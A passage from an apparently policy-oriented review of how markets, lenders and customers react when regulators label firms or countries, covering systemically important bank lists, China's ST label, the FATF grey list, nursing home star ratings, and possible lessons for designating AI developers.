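These numbers don't clearly show that investors changed their minds. The announcement day and the next day together accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of the seven-day gain of 3.26%. The rest came on the other five days, three of which were before the announcement. The gain was also confined to the euro zone, where bank shares rose 5.84% over the seven days, while those elsewhere in Europe fell 0.78%. Since the list covered both groups, some other news about euro-zone banks may explain much of the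 difference.

The first-day fall is also uncertain. It was statistically significant in three of the four tests, but not in the one designed to account for all the banks sharing a date.

The cost of extra capital doesn't explain the fall well either. Shares of listed banks fell by about 1.8% on the day in countries that imposed no additional capital buffer on them, compared with 0.8% for banks that faced a buffer. Andrieș and colleagues suggest that shareholders valued the buffer because it made failure less likely.

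The results support the idea that surprise matters. With other characteristics held constant, shares in the banks that supervisors had chosen by judgement did 1.4 percentage points worse than shares in other listed banks on the day, and 5.2 points better over the following five days.

Most national authorities named their banks before the EU list came out. Around the dates of the national announcements, the shares of 64 banks fell by an average of 0.63% on the day and another 3.47% over the next five days. But one bank, with an abnormal return of almost −98%, accounts for about 1.5 percentage points of the five-day average. A test based on how many banks rose and fell showed nothing unusual.

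### Conflicting results for global banks

Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt studied 300 large international banks in *The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-to-Fail in Banking* (2015). *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?* (Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues, 2020) reports that bank shares in that study fell after many announcements of new regulation, but that the first official list of global banks had a positive effect that partly offset this. Investors apparently disliked the new rules but took the list as a sign that the state would support the banks on it.

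Andrieș and colleagues found the opposite for the same announcement. The shares of 28 listed banks fell, and the losses continued over the next five days. Steven Ongena worked on both papers, so the disagreement more likely comes from their different samples and ways of calculating normal returns than from rival schools of thought. Both choices matter a great deal in a week as turbulent as that one.

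Bellia and colleagues, in a paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried to settle the matter by looking at more announcements. Their event study covered 46 European banks and ten announcements from 2009 to 2017, including two lists leaked to the *Financial Times*. They found no significant difference between the share price movements of global banks and those of other banks around any of the announcements.

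CDS spreads did differ at first between global banks and other banks. In the three days around the first leak, in November 2009, the average spread on senior debt (which a failed bank must repay before its subordinated debt) fell by 1.1 basis points at global banks and rose by 3.7 at other banks. Around the second leak a year later, spreads rose by 3.7 basis points at global banks and 18.8 at the others. Bellia and colleagues infer that creditors saw global status as a form of protection.

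But the second leaked list contained the same 24 banks as the first, so it can't have told investors much about who would be designated. Ireland was also heading for an international rescue that month, which was bad news for smaller European banks. Bellia and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for the default risk of each bank's home country, but the repeated list is still unlikely to have caused the largest difference in the study.

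They then concentrated on eleven banks with scores near the cut-off for the global list, whose status was harder to predict:

- **Joining in 2011:** Spreads on senior debt fell for banks that the official list added to the leaked one, while they rose for banks whose status hadn't changed. The statistical evidence for a difference is weak.
- **Leaving in 2012:** Spreads on subordinated debt fell further for the banks that left than for the others.
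- **Leaving in 2015 and 2017:** Spreads on both kinds of debt did worse for the banks that left.

If creditors valued the label as a promise of rescue, they should have disliked banks losing it in 2012 too. Bellia and colleagues suggest that some banks leaving the list that year had credibly promised to become less risky. Each later result depends on a single bank, BBVA in 2015 and the French group BPCE in 2017, so any other news about that bank would have looked like an effect of leaving the list. The effects were also small. Each departing bank's senior spread rose by around 3 basis points over three days relative to other banks near the cut-off, which adds about €3,000 a year to the cost of insuring €10 million of debt.

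### When the capital requirement changes

A bank that moves between steps on the global list keeps the label but gets a different capital buffer. Gündüz (2020), in *The market impact of systemic risk capital surcharges*, a paper for Germany's central bank, studied 24 changes to the list between 2013 and 2017. In 19 of them a bank moved between steps, and in the other five a bank joined or left the list.

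Gündüz compared each bank's CDS spread with those of other global banks for 90 trading days before and after the announcement. To combine moves in both directions, Gündüz reversed the sign of the spread changes for banks whose capital requirement fell. Spreads did not change significantly from the day before the announcement to the day after, but over the following weeks they moved in the same direction as the requirement. The cumulative difference reached about 6%, equivalent to a rise from 100 to 106 basis points for a bank whose requirement rose. After about 70 days, spreads were back where they had started. Over the whole period, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

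Insurance against a bank's default became more expensive when the bank had to hold more capital, which is odd because capital protects creditors. Gündüz suggests that investors expected lower profits and stricter supervision, or that they took the higher requirement as a warning about the bank and bought more insurance. The later fall in price might mean that the bank had adjusted to the requirement, for instance by moving into safer assets.

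The timing makes these explanations doubtful. The list is public, and traders in a busy market should not need weeks to react to it. A separate analysis found that the spreads of banks moving up were already rising unusually fast one to two months before the announcement. Investors may have predicted the moves from the banks' accounts, but 24 changes on five dates are too few to rule out coincidence. The study does show fairly clearly that the change in requirements had no detectable lasting effect on the price of insuring the banks' debt.

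### Why insurers' shares rose

Insurers provide a better test than banks of whether investors treat a designation as a promise of rescue. Governments had bailed out banks many times, so investors probably expected them to do it again, whether or not a bank was designated. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What's the Value of a TBTF Guaranty?*, no national government had rescued a large insurer before the United States saved AIG in September 2008.

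Kathryn Dewenter and Leigh Riddick studied eight announcements, from the AIG rescue to July 2013, when the Financial Stability Board named nine insurers as globally important. Those insurers' shares had an abnormal return of 11.7% over the eight announcements, worth $17.2 billion in total. The riskiest insurers gained most, and the apparent value of a guarantee was greatest in countries with weaker insurance regulation. Other large insurers in the same countries had no significant average gain.

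This is the best evidence that shareholders can welcome designation, but the estimate reflects much more than the effect of the label. The AIG rescue was one of the eight events, and it gave investors a reason to expect rescues even without a published list. Investors also reacted up to a year before they learned the names. The duties were still distant, since the extra capital requirement was not due to apply until 2019. The board abandoned the list in 2022.

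The insurers' bonds, however, lost 2.5%, and option prices implied that investors expected the companies' assets to become about 15% riskier. Dewenter and Riddick interpret the added risk as moral hazard. Yet if investors had expected the state to protect bondholders, bond prices should have risen. Investors may have expected a rescue to protect policyholders, who provide most of an insurer's funding, but leave bondholders with some losses.

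### Comparing shareholders with creditors

Share prices alone can't show whether investors are reacting to new duties, signs of danger or the prospect of rescue, but looking at debt as well narrows the possibilities. In the table, a rise in CDS spreads counts as a fall in the value of debt.

| Shares | Debt | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Bad news about the firm | EU list on the day of the announcement |
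| Down | Up | Costly duties that make the firm safer | National lists of important banks, in one study |
| Up | Up | Expected rescue or better supervision | EU list over the surrounding week |
| Up | Down | More risk, partly at creditors' expense | Globally important insurers |

According to Andrieș and colleagues, the study of national lists (Bekaert and Breckenfelder, 2019) found that share prices fell and bond prices rose at designated banks relative to other banks, as they should if the capital buffer is costly. The paper also reports a cumulative share-price loss that reached 30% after two quarters, which is far too large for a buffer of at most 2% of risk-weighted assets to explain. Over such a long period, other differences between large and small banks could easily have affected the result.

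Shares of euro-zone banks rose when the European Central Bank first named the banks it would supervise directly. Andrieș and colleagues link the rise to too-big-to-fail status, but investors may have thought the new supervisor would be better than the old ones.

Investors' belief in rescue also changes with what governments do. In 2013 Cyprus made large depositors and bondholders at its two biggest banks bear losses. Bellia and colleagues cite research showing that CDS spreads at European banks rose after losses of this kind, especially after Cyprus. Gündüz cites Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2018), who found that CDS prices implied a much lower chance of rescue for America's global banks after the financial crisis than before it. The same list could therefore have a different effect if published in 2017 rather than 2009.

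### How investors react to a failing grade

Stress tests estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. When regulators publish the results, they sort banks into categories, much as a designation does, but failing is plainly worse than passing.

*Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (Ahnert, Vogt, Vonhoff and Weigert, 2020) covers twelve American and European stress tests from 2010 to 2018. Passing banks' shares rose and their CDS spreads fell, while failing banks' shares fell and their spreads rose. Shareholders and creditors therefore reacted the same way, which they often don't when regulators designate a bank as systemically important.

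Share prices move in opposite directions because investors were uncertain before the results. Suppose they think a bank has an 80% chance of passing, and that its shares will be worth €101 if it passes and €96 if it fails. They will pay about €100 beforehand. A pass then raises the price by 1% and a failure lowers it by 4%. The average change across many such banks would be near zero, even though investors learned something from every result.

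Investors sometimes predict which firms regulators will single out and learn mainly from the details. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise more capital. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino concluded in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014) that investors had largely worked out which banks would need more capital, but not how much. Banks that needed more than investors expected lost more value.

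A failing grade can also bring immediate restrictions. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to increase payouts to shareholders, citing weaknesses in the bank's capital planning, and the shares fell by about 5% the next day. The fall reflected both the delayed payouts and what shareholders had learned about the bank.

### Do markets care more about size than status?

Andrieș and colleagues conclude that the EU list mattered only for large institutions. When they divided the listed banks into larger and smaller halves, the market reaction was statistically significant only for the larger half. Banks with twice the assets had first-day returns about 0.2 percentage points lower.

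But every bank in that comparison was on the list, so the result shows that the same label affects large and small banks differently, not that investors ignore labels and look at size. Shares in small banks also tend to trade less often, which makes a reaction harder to detect. And the difference didn't last, since size had no significant effect on share returns over the following five days.

A better test would compare banks of similar size, only some of which had the label. Banks near the global cut-off come closest to this. Changes in their status sometimes moved CDS spreads by a few basis points, so the label seems to matter a little, but the direction was inconsistent. Investors learn little when the largest banks, such as HSBC, are listed again each year.

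National labels also weaken the comparison between global banks and others. Of the 33 banks in the Joint Research Centre's sample that were not always on the global list, the European Banking Authority classed 24 as nationally important between 2015 and 2018. In those years the study was partly comparing banks with two labels to banks with one. The claim that size matters more than status is plausible for the biggest banks, mainly because everyone can predict their status from their size, but nobody has shown it for banks near the cut-off.

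### What carries over to AI developers

Investors could read a bank's designation as a promise of rescue because governments had recently rescued banks. No government appears to have announced a policy of rescuing AI developers. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government might guarantee borrowing to build AI infrastructure, but soon withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because other companies would replace any developer that failed.

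Investors might begin to expect a government rescue, even without an announcement, if armed forces or hospitals came to depend on a single developer. An exclusion order gives them less reason to expect one, because the government is declaring that it can do without the company. The gains made by insurers' shareholders are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to an excluded developer.

The lesson about surprise applies better to these developers. Under California's and New York's laws, investors can usually guess which developers count as large, so an entry on New York's register should hardly move prices. The duties are also cheap relative to the companies' value. If a developer worth $500 billion spent $10 million a year on them, and investors valued that cost at 20 times the yearly amount, the developer's value would fall by $200 million, or 0.04%. Investors could learn much more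 from a designation based on officials' judgement, and an auditor's finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules would resemble a failed stress test.

Investors' reactions will be difficult to measure. Some leading developers have no publicly traded shares. Others belong to much larger companies. If designation cut the value of an AI business by 20%, and that business made up 5% of its parent's value, the parent's shares would fall by only 1%. Small effects would be hard to detect even for a company that only develops AI. If its abnormal return typically varied by 2.5% a day, the typical variation over three days would be about 4.3%, and a researcher studying a single designation could not confidently distinguish an effect smaller than about 8.5% from noise.

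## Do traders, lenders and customers avoid labelled firms?

Researchers can check whether people stop dealing with a designated firm by looking beyond share prices to trading, lending and sales. Some of the oldest evidence comes from stock exchanges that mark risky companies so that every trader sees the warning.

### China's Special Treatment label

In 1998 the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges began putting the letters ST, for Special Treatment, in front of the names of troubled companies. Bai, Liu and Song (2004), in *Bad News is Good News*, studied the 66 companies that got the label by the end of 2000. Under the rules of the time, a company typically became ST for one of these reasons:

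- It had lost money for two years in a row, as 39 of the 66 had.
- Its shareholders' equity was worth less than the face value of its shares.
- Its auditors gave a negative opinion of its accounts or said they couldn't form one.
- Its business had stopped with no hope of restarting within three months, or it faced a damaging lawsuit.

The label came with restrictions. The price of an ST share could move by at most 5% a day, against 10% for an ordinary share, and the company had to have its half-year accounts audited. If it lost money for another year, its shares traded only on Fridays, and the exchange delisted it if it failed to make a profit the year after that. A company that recovered could lose the label, and 38 of the 66 lost it within two years.

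The exchanges have since changed the rules, and \*ST now marks companies that may be delisted, while plain ST marks those with other serious problems. In June 2024, 55 companies were tagged \*ST and 44 were tagged ST, according to Global Times' *CSRC highly values protection for investors caught up in delisting process* (2024).

If traders avoid a labelled company, its share price should fall until other investors are willing to buy. Bai and colleagues found no significant abnormal return around the announcement of the label. They suggest that investors had already predicted it from the company's annual report. From three months before the label to two years after it, the shares beat the market by an average of 31.8 percentage points.

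The label seems to have made these companies attractive to buy. The government rationed new stock market listings, so a company that already had one was valuable even if its business was failing. The largest shareholder, usually a state-owned enterprise, was normally secure. But once a company was at risk of delisting, local officials pressed that shareholder to rescue it or give up control to someone who would. Within two years, 35 of the 66 companies had a new largest shareholder, whereas fewer than 5% of listed companies changed hands in an ordinary year. Over the same two years, 24 of the 66 changed their main business.

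Hong Kong and Macau Industrial got the label in April 2000. A new controlling shareholder then put its own main asset, a computer newspaper, into the company. The newspaper contributed 67 million yuan to profit in 2000, but the company reported a total profit of 28 million, so the rest of the business must have lost about 39 million. The exchange removed the label in March 2001. Over the two years allowed for a recovery, the shares beat the market by 59.8%.

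Bai and colleagues use the price rises to estimate what control of a company is worth. Suppose a bidder spends an amount *I* on improving a company and owns a fraction *α* of it. The bidder gets back *αI* through its own shares, so the rescue costs it (1 − *α*)*I*. With probability *φ* the rescue works, and the bidder enjoys private benefits *B*, such as cheap access to the company's money. If competition pushes the winning bidder to the point where it only breaks even, then:

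*φB* = (1 − *α*)*I*

In the average labelled company, the largest shareholder owned 38.6% and the shares gained 31.8%. Of the labelled companies, 58% lost the label in time. These figures imply that *B* is about 34% of the company's value, close to the 33.5% that Bai and colleagues report. Other shareholders may pay for much of that benefit, so the price rise doesn't show that labelled companies had become well run.

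The comparison group is also weak, because Bai and colleagues compared labelled companies with the whole market rather than with unlabelled companies that had made similar losses. Companies picked after two bad years will often have a better third year anyway. But the shares gained more where the other large shareholders had concentrated holdings and could more easily mount a challenge, which a recovery in business alone wouldn't explain. Returns relative to the market ranged from a loss of 57% to a gain of 249%.

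The evidence on trading volume is more limited. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) notes that ST shares trade less actively than ordinary ones. This could be because investors avoid the label, the price limits restrict trading, or few people wanted to trade these shares even before they were labelled.

It is even harder to show that the label cuts a company's credit, because banks would charge a company more after two years of losses even without the label. A convincing study would compare loans to companies that just met the criteria with loans to those that just missed them. The label raised share prices less at companies with more debt. Bai and colleagues argue that heavy debts made a rescue less likely to work and left less for the new owner to gain.

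A company can also lose the label by reporting better profits without improving its business. *Special treatment regulation in China* reports that most companies had lost the label by the third year, and examines whether they did so by manipulating earnings or shopping for a more lenient auditor. Under the two-year rule, a company that expected a second loss could write off all its doubtful assets that year, which made it easier to report a profit in the third. It could also sell a building or get its parent company to buy its products at a generous price. Ming Jian and T.J. Wong found in 2010 that Chinese companies used sales to related firms to prop up their earnings when they needed to keep their listing. The exchanges now exclude one-off gains when they test whether a company made a loss.

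### India's graded lists

The Chinese label marks companies with weak accounts or other serious problems. India's Graded Surveillance Measure, which the exchanges and the market regulator introduced in 2017, covers shares whose price looks too high for the company's finances. The original version had six stages. At the first stage, traders could no longer buy and sell the same shares within a day without taking delivery, and the daily price limit was 5% or less. By the third, the shares traded once a week, and buyers had to put down a deposit equal to the value of their purchase. At the sixth, the shares traded once a month, their price couldn't rise, and the deposit was twice the purchase value.

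At that last stage, someone who wanted to buy 100,000 rupees of shares would have needed another 200,000 rupees for the deposit. Few people would bother, whatever they thought of the company, so a collapse in trading would be almost no evidence of stigma.

A separate list, the Additional Surveillance Measure, covers shares with unusual price swings or trading. The exchanges state that inclusion is purely for market surveillance and is not an adverse action against the company. In February 2023 they added Adani Enterprises, after a short seller accused the Adani group of fraud and the shares fell heavily. Comparing the shares before and after they were added could not separate the effect of inclusion from that of the accusations. Such comparisons are unreliable for the whole list, because shares are added after unusual trading, which usually subsides by itself.

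In August 2017 the regulator told the exchanges to move 331 suspected shell companies straight to the sixth stage. Two of them, J. Kumar Infraprojects and Prakash Industries, appealed, and within days a tribunal suspended the restrictions on them because the regulator had acted without a proper investigation. Cases like these can help separate the effect of the label from the effect of the trading limits, because the limits ended while the public accusation was still recent. But two companies are too few to support a conclusion.

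### Is it the label or the trading limit?

A tight price limit can make investors' reaction look smaller than it is. Suppose bad news should lower a share's price by 20%. The price would reach that level on the third day with a 10% daily limit and on the fifth with a 5% limit. A researcher who measured only the first three days under the 5% limit would record a fall of about 14%, even if every investor wanted to sell at once.

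The limits can also change how people trade. Jiang and Xiong describe a concern that speculators exploit daily limits at other investors' expense. Others worry about a magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before a share hits its limit and so push it there faster. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* finds that the prices of both ordinary and ST shares instead tended to slow down as they approached the limit.

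The clearest evidence that trading rules matter by themselves is the market's reaction to a draft rule. On Friday 27 July 2012, the Shanghai exchange proposed letting labelled shares fall by 5% a day but rise by only 1%. On the next trading day, 106 of the 110 labelled (ST and \*ST) shares fell to their lower limit, according to *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017). These companies already had the label, so it can't explain the fall.

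Without the limit, the price would probably have fallen by more than 5%. Under the draft rule, a share that lost 5% in one day would have needed six days of maximum gains to recover. But the draft may also have convinced investors that regulators wanted labelled companies off the exchange, so part of the fall may reflect fear of delisting.

On Shanghai's STAR market and Shenzhen's ChiNext board, shares labelled ST have the same 20% daily price limit as other shares. In June 2025 the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges proposed raising the limit for ST shares on their main boards to the ordinary 10%. If labelled shares still traded less than similar unlabelled ones under equal limits, the cause would have to be the label or the company's problems.

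### The grey list of countries

In lending and cross-border business, the best-studied label applies to countries, not firms. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Three times a year it publishes a list, commonly called the grey list, of countries that have serious gaps in their defences and are working with the FATF to close them. A separate blacklist covers countries that don't cooperate.

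Grey-listing a country doesn't formally restrict any transaction, but banks may decide that business with it is no longer worth the extra checks, a response known as de-risking. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to where their money is at risk.

Economists disagree about how much this happens:

- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), measured foreign investment and lending.
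- Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, studied similar flows with newer data and also looked at what happened when countries left the list.
- Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, counted customer payments on SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international transfers.
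- Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, reran earlier models that had appeared to show a large effect.

| Study | Comparison | Change with listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, of which 28 were grey-listed, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, average around listing | 86 countries, of which 45 were grey-listed, 2000–2024 | Capital inflows down 2.3% of quarterly GDP |
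| Lagarda and Verastegui, jump at listing | The same country just before and just after | Capital inflows down 1.4% of quarterly GDP |
| Collin and colleagues | More than 200 countries, 2004–2014 | Payments received down 7–10%, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Listed and never-listed countries | No significant fall in cross-border bank lending |

For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion per quarter, the IMF paper's estimate would mean losing $1.9 billion of inflows per quarter, and the smallest estimate for capital inflows would mean losing about $360 million. Both losses are serious, but only the first is similar in size to those in a financial crisis. Kida and Paetzold point out that a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in their data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

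Countries on the grey list often have other problems that deter investors. To account for these, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from exchange rates, currency reserves, credit ratings, world interest rates and similar data. Their method, double-selection lasso, selects the variables that best predict capital flows and those that best predict grey-listing. It then estimates the effect of listing while holding both groups constant.

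This works only if the controls capture what was going wrong in the country. The domestic controls were a year old, because newer figures might already reflect the listing. They could therefore miss a political or banking crisis that began a few months before the listing, which would make the list look more harmful than it was. Quarters around a grey-listing also made up only about 0.7% of the data.

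The estimate also depends on the period. The 7.6% is an average over seven quarters, from three before the listing to three after. With only one quarter on each side, it falls to 4.8%. Kida and Paetzold could not tell whether the longer period includes more of the list's effect or more unrelated problems. Inflows fell sharply around the listing and then recovered, perhaps because investors overreacted before they knew how the country would cope.

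Lagarda and Verastegui partly avoid the selection problem by comparing each country with itself in the year or so before and after its listing. A country's institutions change little in that time, so a sudden drop in the quarter of publication is more likely to come from the list. As a check, they repeated the calculation 500 times with the listing dates moved to other quarters in which FATF had published a list, and found effects close to zero.

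They also found that inflows rose again when a country left the list, but by only 40–70% of the original drop. They attribute this to the cost of rebuilding relationships between banks. The figure covers only the months around the exit, so the rest of the money might have returned earlier, as the country made progress, or might return later.

The strongest challenge to these results concerns missing data. An earlier study had found that listing cut cross-border bank lending by around 15%, more than the typical fall during the financial crisis. But it covered only ten of the 47 listed countries because data for its control variables were missing. When Case-Ruchala and Nance dropped the controls and restored the other countries, the estimated drop shrank to less than 3% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no harm to foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows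 or World Bank aid.

The data are also compatible with a fall of about 6% in bank lending, so they don't show that the list has no effect. The estimate is an average over a country's whole time on the list, so it could be near zero even if money left for a few quarters and then came back. Grey-listing most plausibly causes a modest drop in inflows, concentrated around the time of listing, and the IMF paper's figure is probably too high.

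### What this means for firms

None of these studies measures what happens when a government names a firm as high-risk. A country label covers thousands of businesses, most of which don't launder money, and a bank abroad may know little about any of them. A label on a single firm is more precise, but the people who deal with that firm may already know it well.

Case-Ruchala and Nance explain their results partly by the other sources banks use to judge risk. Banks have to consult many official lists, some of which conflict, and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies. A bank that has a profile of a particular exporter learns little more from seeing the exporter's home country on the grey list.

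The grey list shows how the cost of extra checks can lead banks to avoid firms. Collin and colleagues cite a British bank's estimate that enhanced checks added £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of an account held for another bank, which would normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. Suppose the extra checks cost £10,000. A bank that earned £100,000 a year from an account would pay for them, but a bank that earned £5,000 would close the account, even if it thought the customer was honest. Small customers are therefore the most likely to lose their accounts, because the checks cost much the same for everyone.

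Stricter rules affect markets differently from a bad label. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi and Roukny) studied FATF's evaluations of countries, not its grey list. Stronger policies against money laundering reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4%, mostly in goods useful for laundering, but raised foreign direct investment by 8%. Long-term investors apparently valued the better controls. A firm might similarly lose some business because it's on a list and gain some because its duties make it more trustworthy.

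### Nursing homes with bad ratings

Families choosing a nursing home have much less information than banks do. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance schemes for older and poorer Americans, pay for much of the care in these homes. The federal agency that runs them publishes inspection results and names up to 88 of the country's roughly 15,000 homes as Special Focus Facilities because of their persistently bad records. Inspectors visit these facilities about twice as often as other homes, and those that don't improve can lose their public funding.

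Comparing a home's occupancy before and after it joins the Special Focus programme would be misleading. These homes have usually had bad inspections for years, so local doctors and families may already have been avoiding them. Regulators can also refuse to pay for new patients at a home that breaks the rules, so its beds may then be empty because of the lost funding rather than the label. No published study seems to have isolated the label's effect on admissions.

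The evidence on ordinary ratings is much better. The agency began publishing detailed quality measures for every home in 2002, and in December 2008 it added a simple overall rating of one to five stars. Studies of the 2002 measures found that patients became only slightly more likely to choose homes with better scores.

The stars had a larger effect. Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky reported in 2016 that, after the ratings came out, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their existing market share and five-star homes gained more than 6% of theirs. A one-star home that had been getting 200 new patients a year in a stable market would get about 184. That loss hurts a business with high fixed costs, but most patients who would have gone to the home still went there.

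That comparison could still reflect other changes in the market. Marcelo Perraillon and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by comparing homes just above and just below the cut-offs between star ratings. Homes that narrowly gained a star had more new admissions in the following six months, and the label itself probably caused the difference. This is the closest thing in the literature to a measurement of stigma, although the study compares neighbouring ratings rather than homes with and without a warning.

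The effect may not last, because the agency keeps updating the ratings and a home can regain a lost star. The effect also depends on whether patients have an alternative. Someone leaving hospital may have only a day or two to find a bed, and may want one close to family. Homes often prefer patients who pay privately or have Medicare, because both usually pay more than Medicaid. Konetzka and colleagues found in 2015 that, by 2010, patients with both Medicare and Medicaid had moved towards the highest-rated homes less than other patients had. A bad rating may therefore leave a home with mostly poorer patients and less money to spend on improving.

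### When do people avoid a labelled firm?

A customer, lender or supplier has good reason to leave a labelled firm if:

extra loss it now expects + cost of extra checks + expected legal penalty > cost of switching

Suppose it would cost a customer $10,000 to switch to another supplier. After a warning about its current supplier, the customer expects to lose $2,000 more from faulty products and spend $3,000 on checks, so it stays. If dealing with the supplier also carried a 1% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost of staying would rise by $10,000 to $15,000, and the customer would leave. These costs can add up to more than the cost of switching even if none of them is large, so it's hard to predict avoidance from the wording of a label alone.

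A label can drive people away when they learn something new from it, and how much they learn depends on what they already knew. Families reacted to a single star, even when it reflected a tiny difference in quality, because they had little other information. Chinese investors barely reacted to the ST announcement because they had already read the annual report. The same label could therefore drive away a firm's small customers without changing how its main bank treats it.

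Legal exposure probably has the strongest effect, though that effect is hard to isolate. Collin and colleagues found that payments received by Iran and North Korea, against which FATF asks governments to take countermeasures, were 33–37% lower in estimates that allow for each country's own trend. But these are only two countries, both under heavy sanctions, and SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks in 2012.

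*Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025), a paper for the Federal Reserve, found that money-laundering risk raises the cost of international payments more in rich countries with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. This is consistent with banks reacting to the threat of punishment. However, Collin and colleagues found that payments to grey-listed countries fell more when they came from countries with weak controls of their own. Banks in those sending countries may worry about losing their accounts at American banks, which would expose them indirectly to the threat of punishment.

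People who can easily avoid a labelled firm don't always do so. Depositors can move their money within minutes and investors can choose among thousands of shares, yet some investors bought ST shares because they expected a rescue. Buyers of a service can't profit from a rescue in that way, so they have less reason to stay if a rival offers something similar. Anthropic's customers, for example, can switch to other AI models, but only some have a legal reason to do so.

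## Do designated firms become safer?

If a high-risk label drives away customers, the firm has a reason to become safer, but it may find it cheaper to change only what the regulator measures. Researchers can judge a designation's effect by the indicators the regulator measures, the firm's conduct or the harm to other people. Most studies use the indicators because they are the easiest to collect.

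Suppose a regulator lists a factory because it releases 100 tonnes of a toxic solvent a year, and pollution from the factory makes ten neighbours ill. The factory could respond in several ways:

| Response | Reported release | Conduct | Neighbours made ill each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculates its releases with a more favourable formula | 60 tonnes | Same | 10 |
| Switches to an equally toxic solvent that the rules don't cover | 0 | Same | 10 |
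| Fits a filter, but most of the illness comes from old waste in the groundwater | 50 tonnes | Better | Nearly 10 |
| Fits a filter, and the illness comes from current releases | 50 tonnes | Better | About 5 |

A regulator that looked only at reported releases would count the switch to another solvent as the greatest success.

### How the global list changed banks

Violon and colleagues compared how listed and unlisted banks changed after the first official list of global banks in 2011. They adjusted for national conditions such as economic growth and public debt, and for most outcomes also for differences in the banks' business. Their main estimates are:

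| Outcome | Change at listed banks relative to others, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Yearly growth of total assets | −5.8 |
| Top-quality capital as a share of total assets | +0.59 |
| Top-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | No clear change |
| Risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets | +4.6 |
| Cash and central bank deposits as a share of total assets | +2.3 |
| Customer loans as a share of total assets | No clear change |
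| Bad loans as a share of all loans | −0.7 (weak evidence) |
| Profit as a share of shareholders' equity | −3.1 |
| Profit as a share of total assets | No clear change |

The clearest change is that listed banks almost stopped growing. Their assets grew by 10.3% a year before 2012 and 0.5% a year afterwards, while growth at the other banks slowed from 12.6% to 8.5%. Violon and colleagues estimated that listing reduced annual growth by 5.0 percentage points even among European banks that had received no state aid. That sample excludes the rescued banks that governments had forced to shrink, whose shrinking could have produced the same pattern.

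The capital results are harder to interpret. Listed banks gained capital relative to their total assets but not relative to their risk-weighted assets, which is the measure that the extra buffer applies to. The two ratios are connected:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets = (capital ÷ total assets) ÷ (risk-weighted assets ÷ total assets)

A bank with €1,000 billion of assets, €50 billion of capital and €400 billion of risk-weighted assets has a risk-weighted ratio of 12.5%. If its capital rises to €56 billion and its risk-weighted assets to €448 billion, the ratio is still 12.5%.

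Whether this bank became safer depends on why its risk-weighted assets rose. If it bought riskier assets, the new capital only offsets the added risk. If regulators raised the weights on assets it already had, it is safer than the unchanged ratio suggests. Violon and colleagues consider the second explanation more likely, because new rules raised the weights on trading and derivatives, which matter more to listed banks, but they can't fully rule out the first.

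Their results for Europe are less reassuring. Relative to other European banks, listed banks' risk-weighted assets rose by 8.4 percentage points as a share of total assets, and their risk-weighted capital ratio fell by 1.7 percentage points. The gain in capital relative to total assets also came mostly from the largest banks, and it disappeared when only listed banks on the lowest step were compared with unlisted banks.

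The fall in return on equity comes mostly from spreading profit over more equity. A bank that earns 0.5% on its assets and funds 4% of them with equity earns 12.5% on that equity. If it raises the equity share to 5%, the return falls to 10%, even though the bank still earns 0.5% on its assets.

Violon and colleagues conclude that two feared side effects, less lending and excessive risk-taking, had not appeared, but that the reforms had not ended the advantage of being too big to fail. Designated banks paid about 0.4 percentage points less interest on deposits than other banks, and designation didn't change that gap. But part of the gap could reflect their more varied business, and insured depositors have little reason to care whether the state would rescue a bank.

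The conclusion about lending is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns loans as a share of assets. Suppose loans make up 43% of a bank's €1,000 billion in assets, and that share stays the same. If assets grow by 6.3% over the year, the bank ends with €457 billion of loans. If they grow by 0.5%, it ends with €432 billion, so customers have €25 billion less credit.

### Less credit for risky borrowers

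Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang (2020), in *GSIB status and corporate lending*, did find a cut in lending when they looked at individual loans. They studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to a company together, from 81 international banking groups in roughly the year before and the year after the first official list. A company whose sales are falling may want less credit from all its banks, so the researchers compared listed and unlisted banks that lent to the same company. The listed banks cut their lending to it by 6% relative to the others.

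Listed banks cut credit to risky companies by about 8% but didn't reduce it for safer ones. Supervisors wanted this change in conduct, but it hurt risky companies that depended on listed banks. Their growth in assets was 2.2% lower, and their growth in investment 5.4% lower, than at similar companies that didn't depend on those banks.

Surprise mattered for lending, as it did for share prices. After the official list came out, banks that the *Financial Times* had correctly named in 2009 cut lending by about 3–5%, while listed banks it had missed cut lending by 10–11%.

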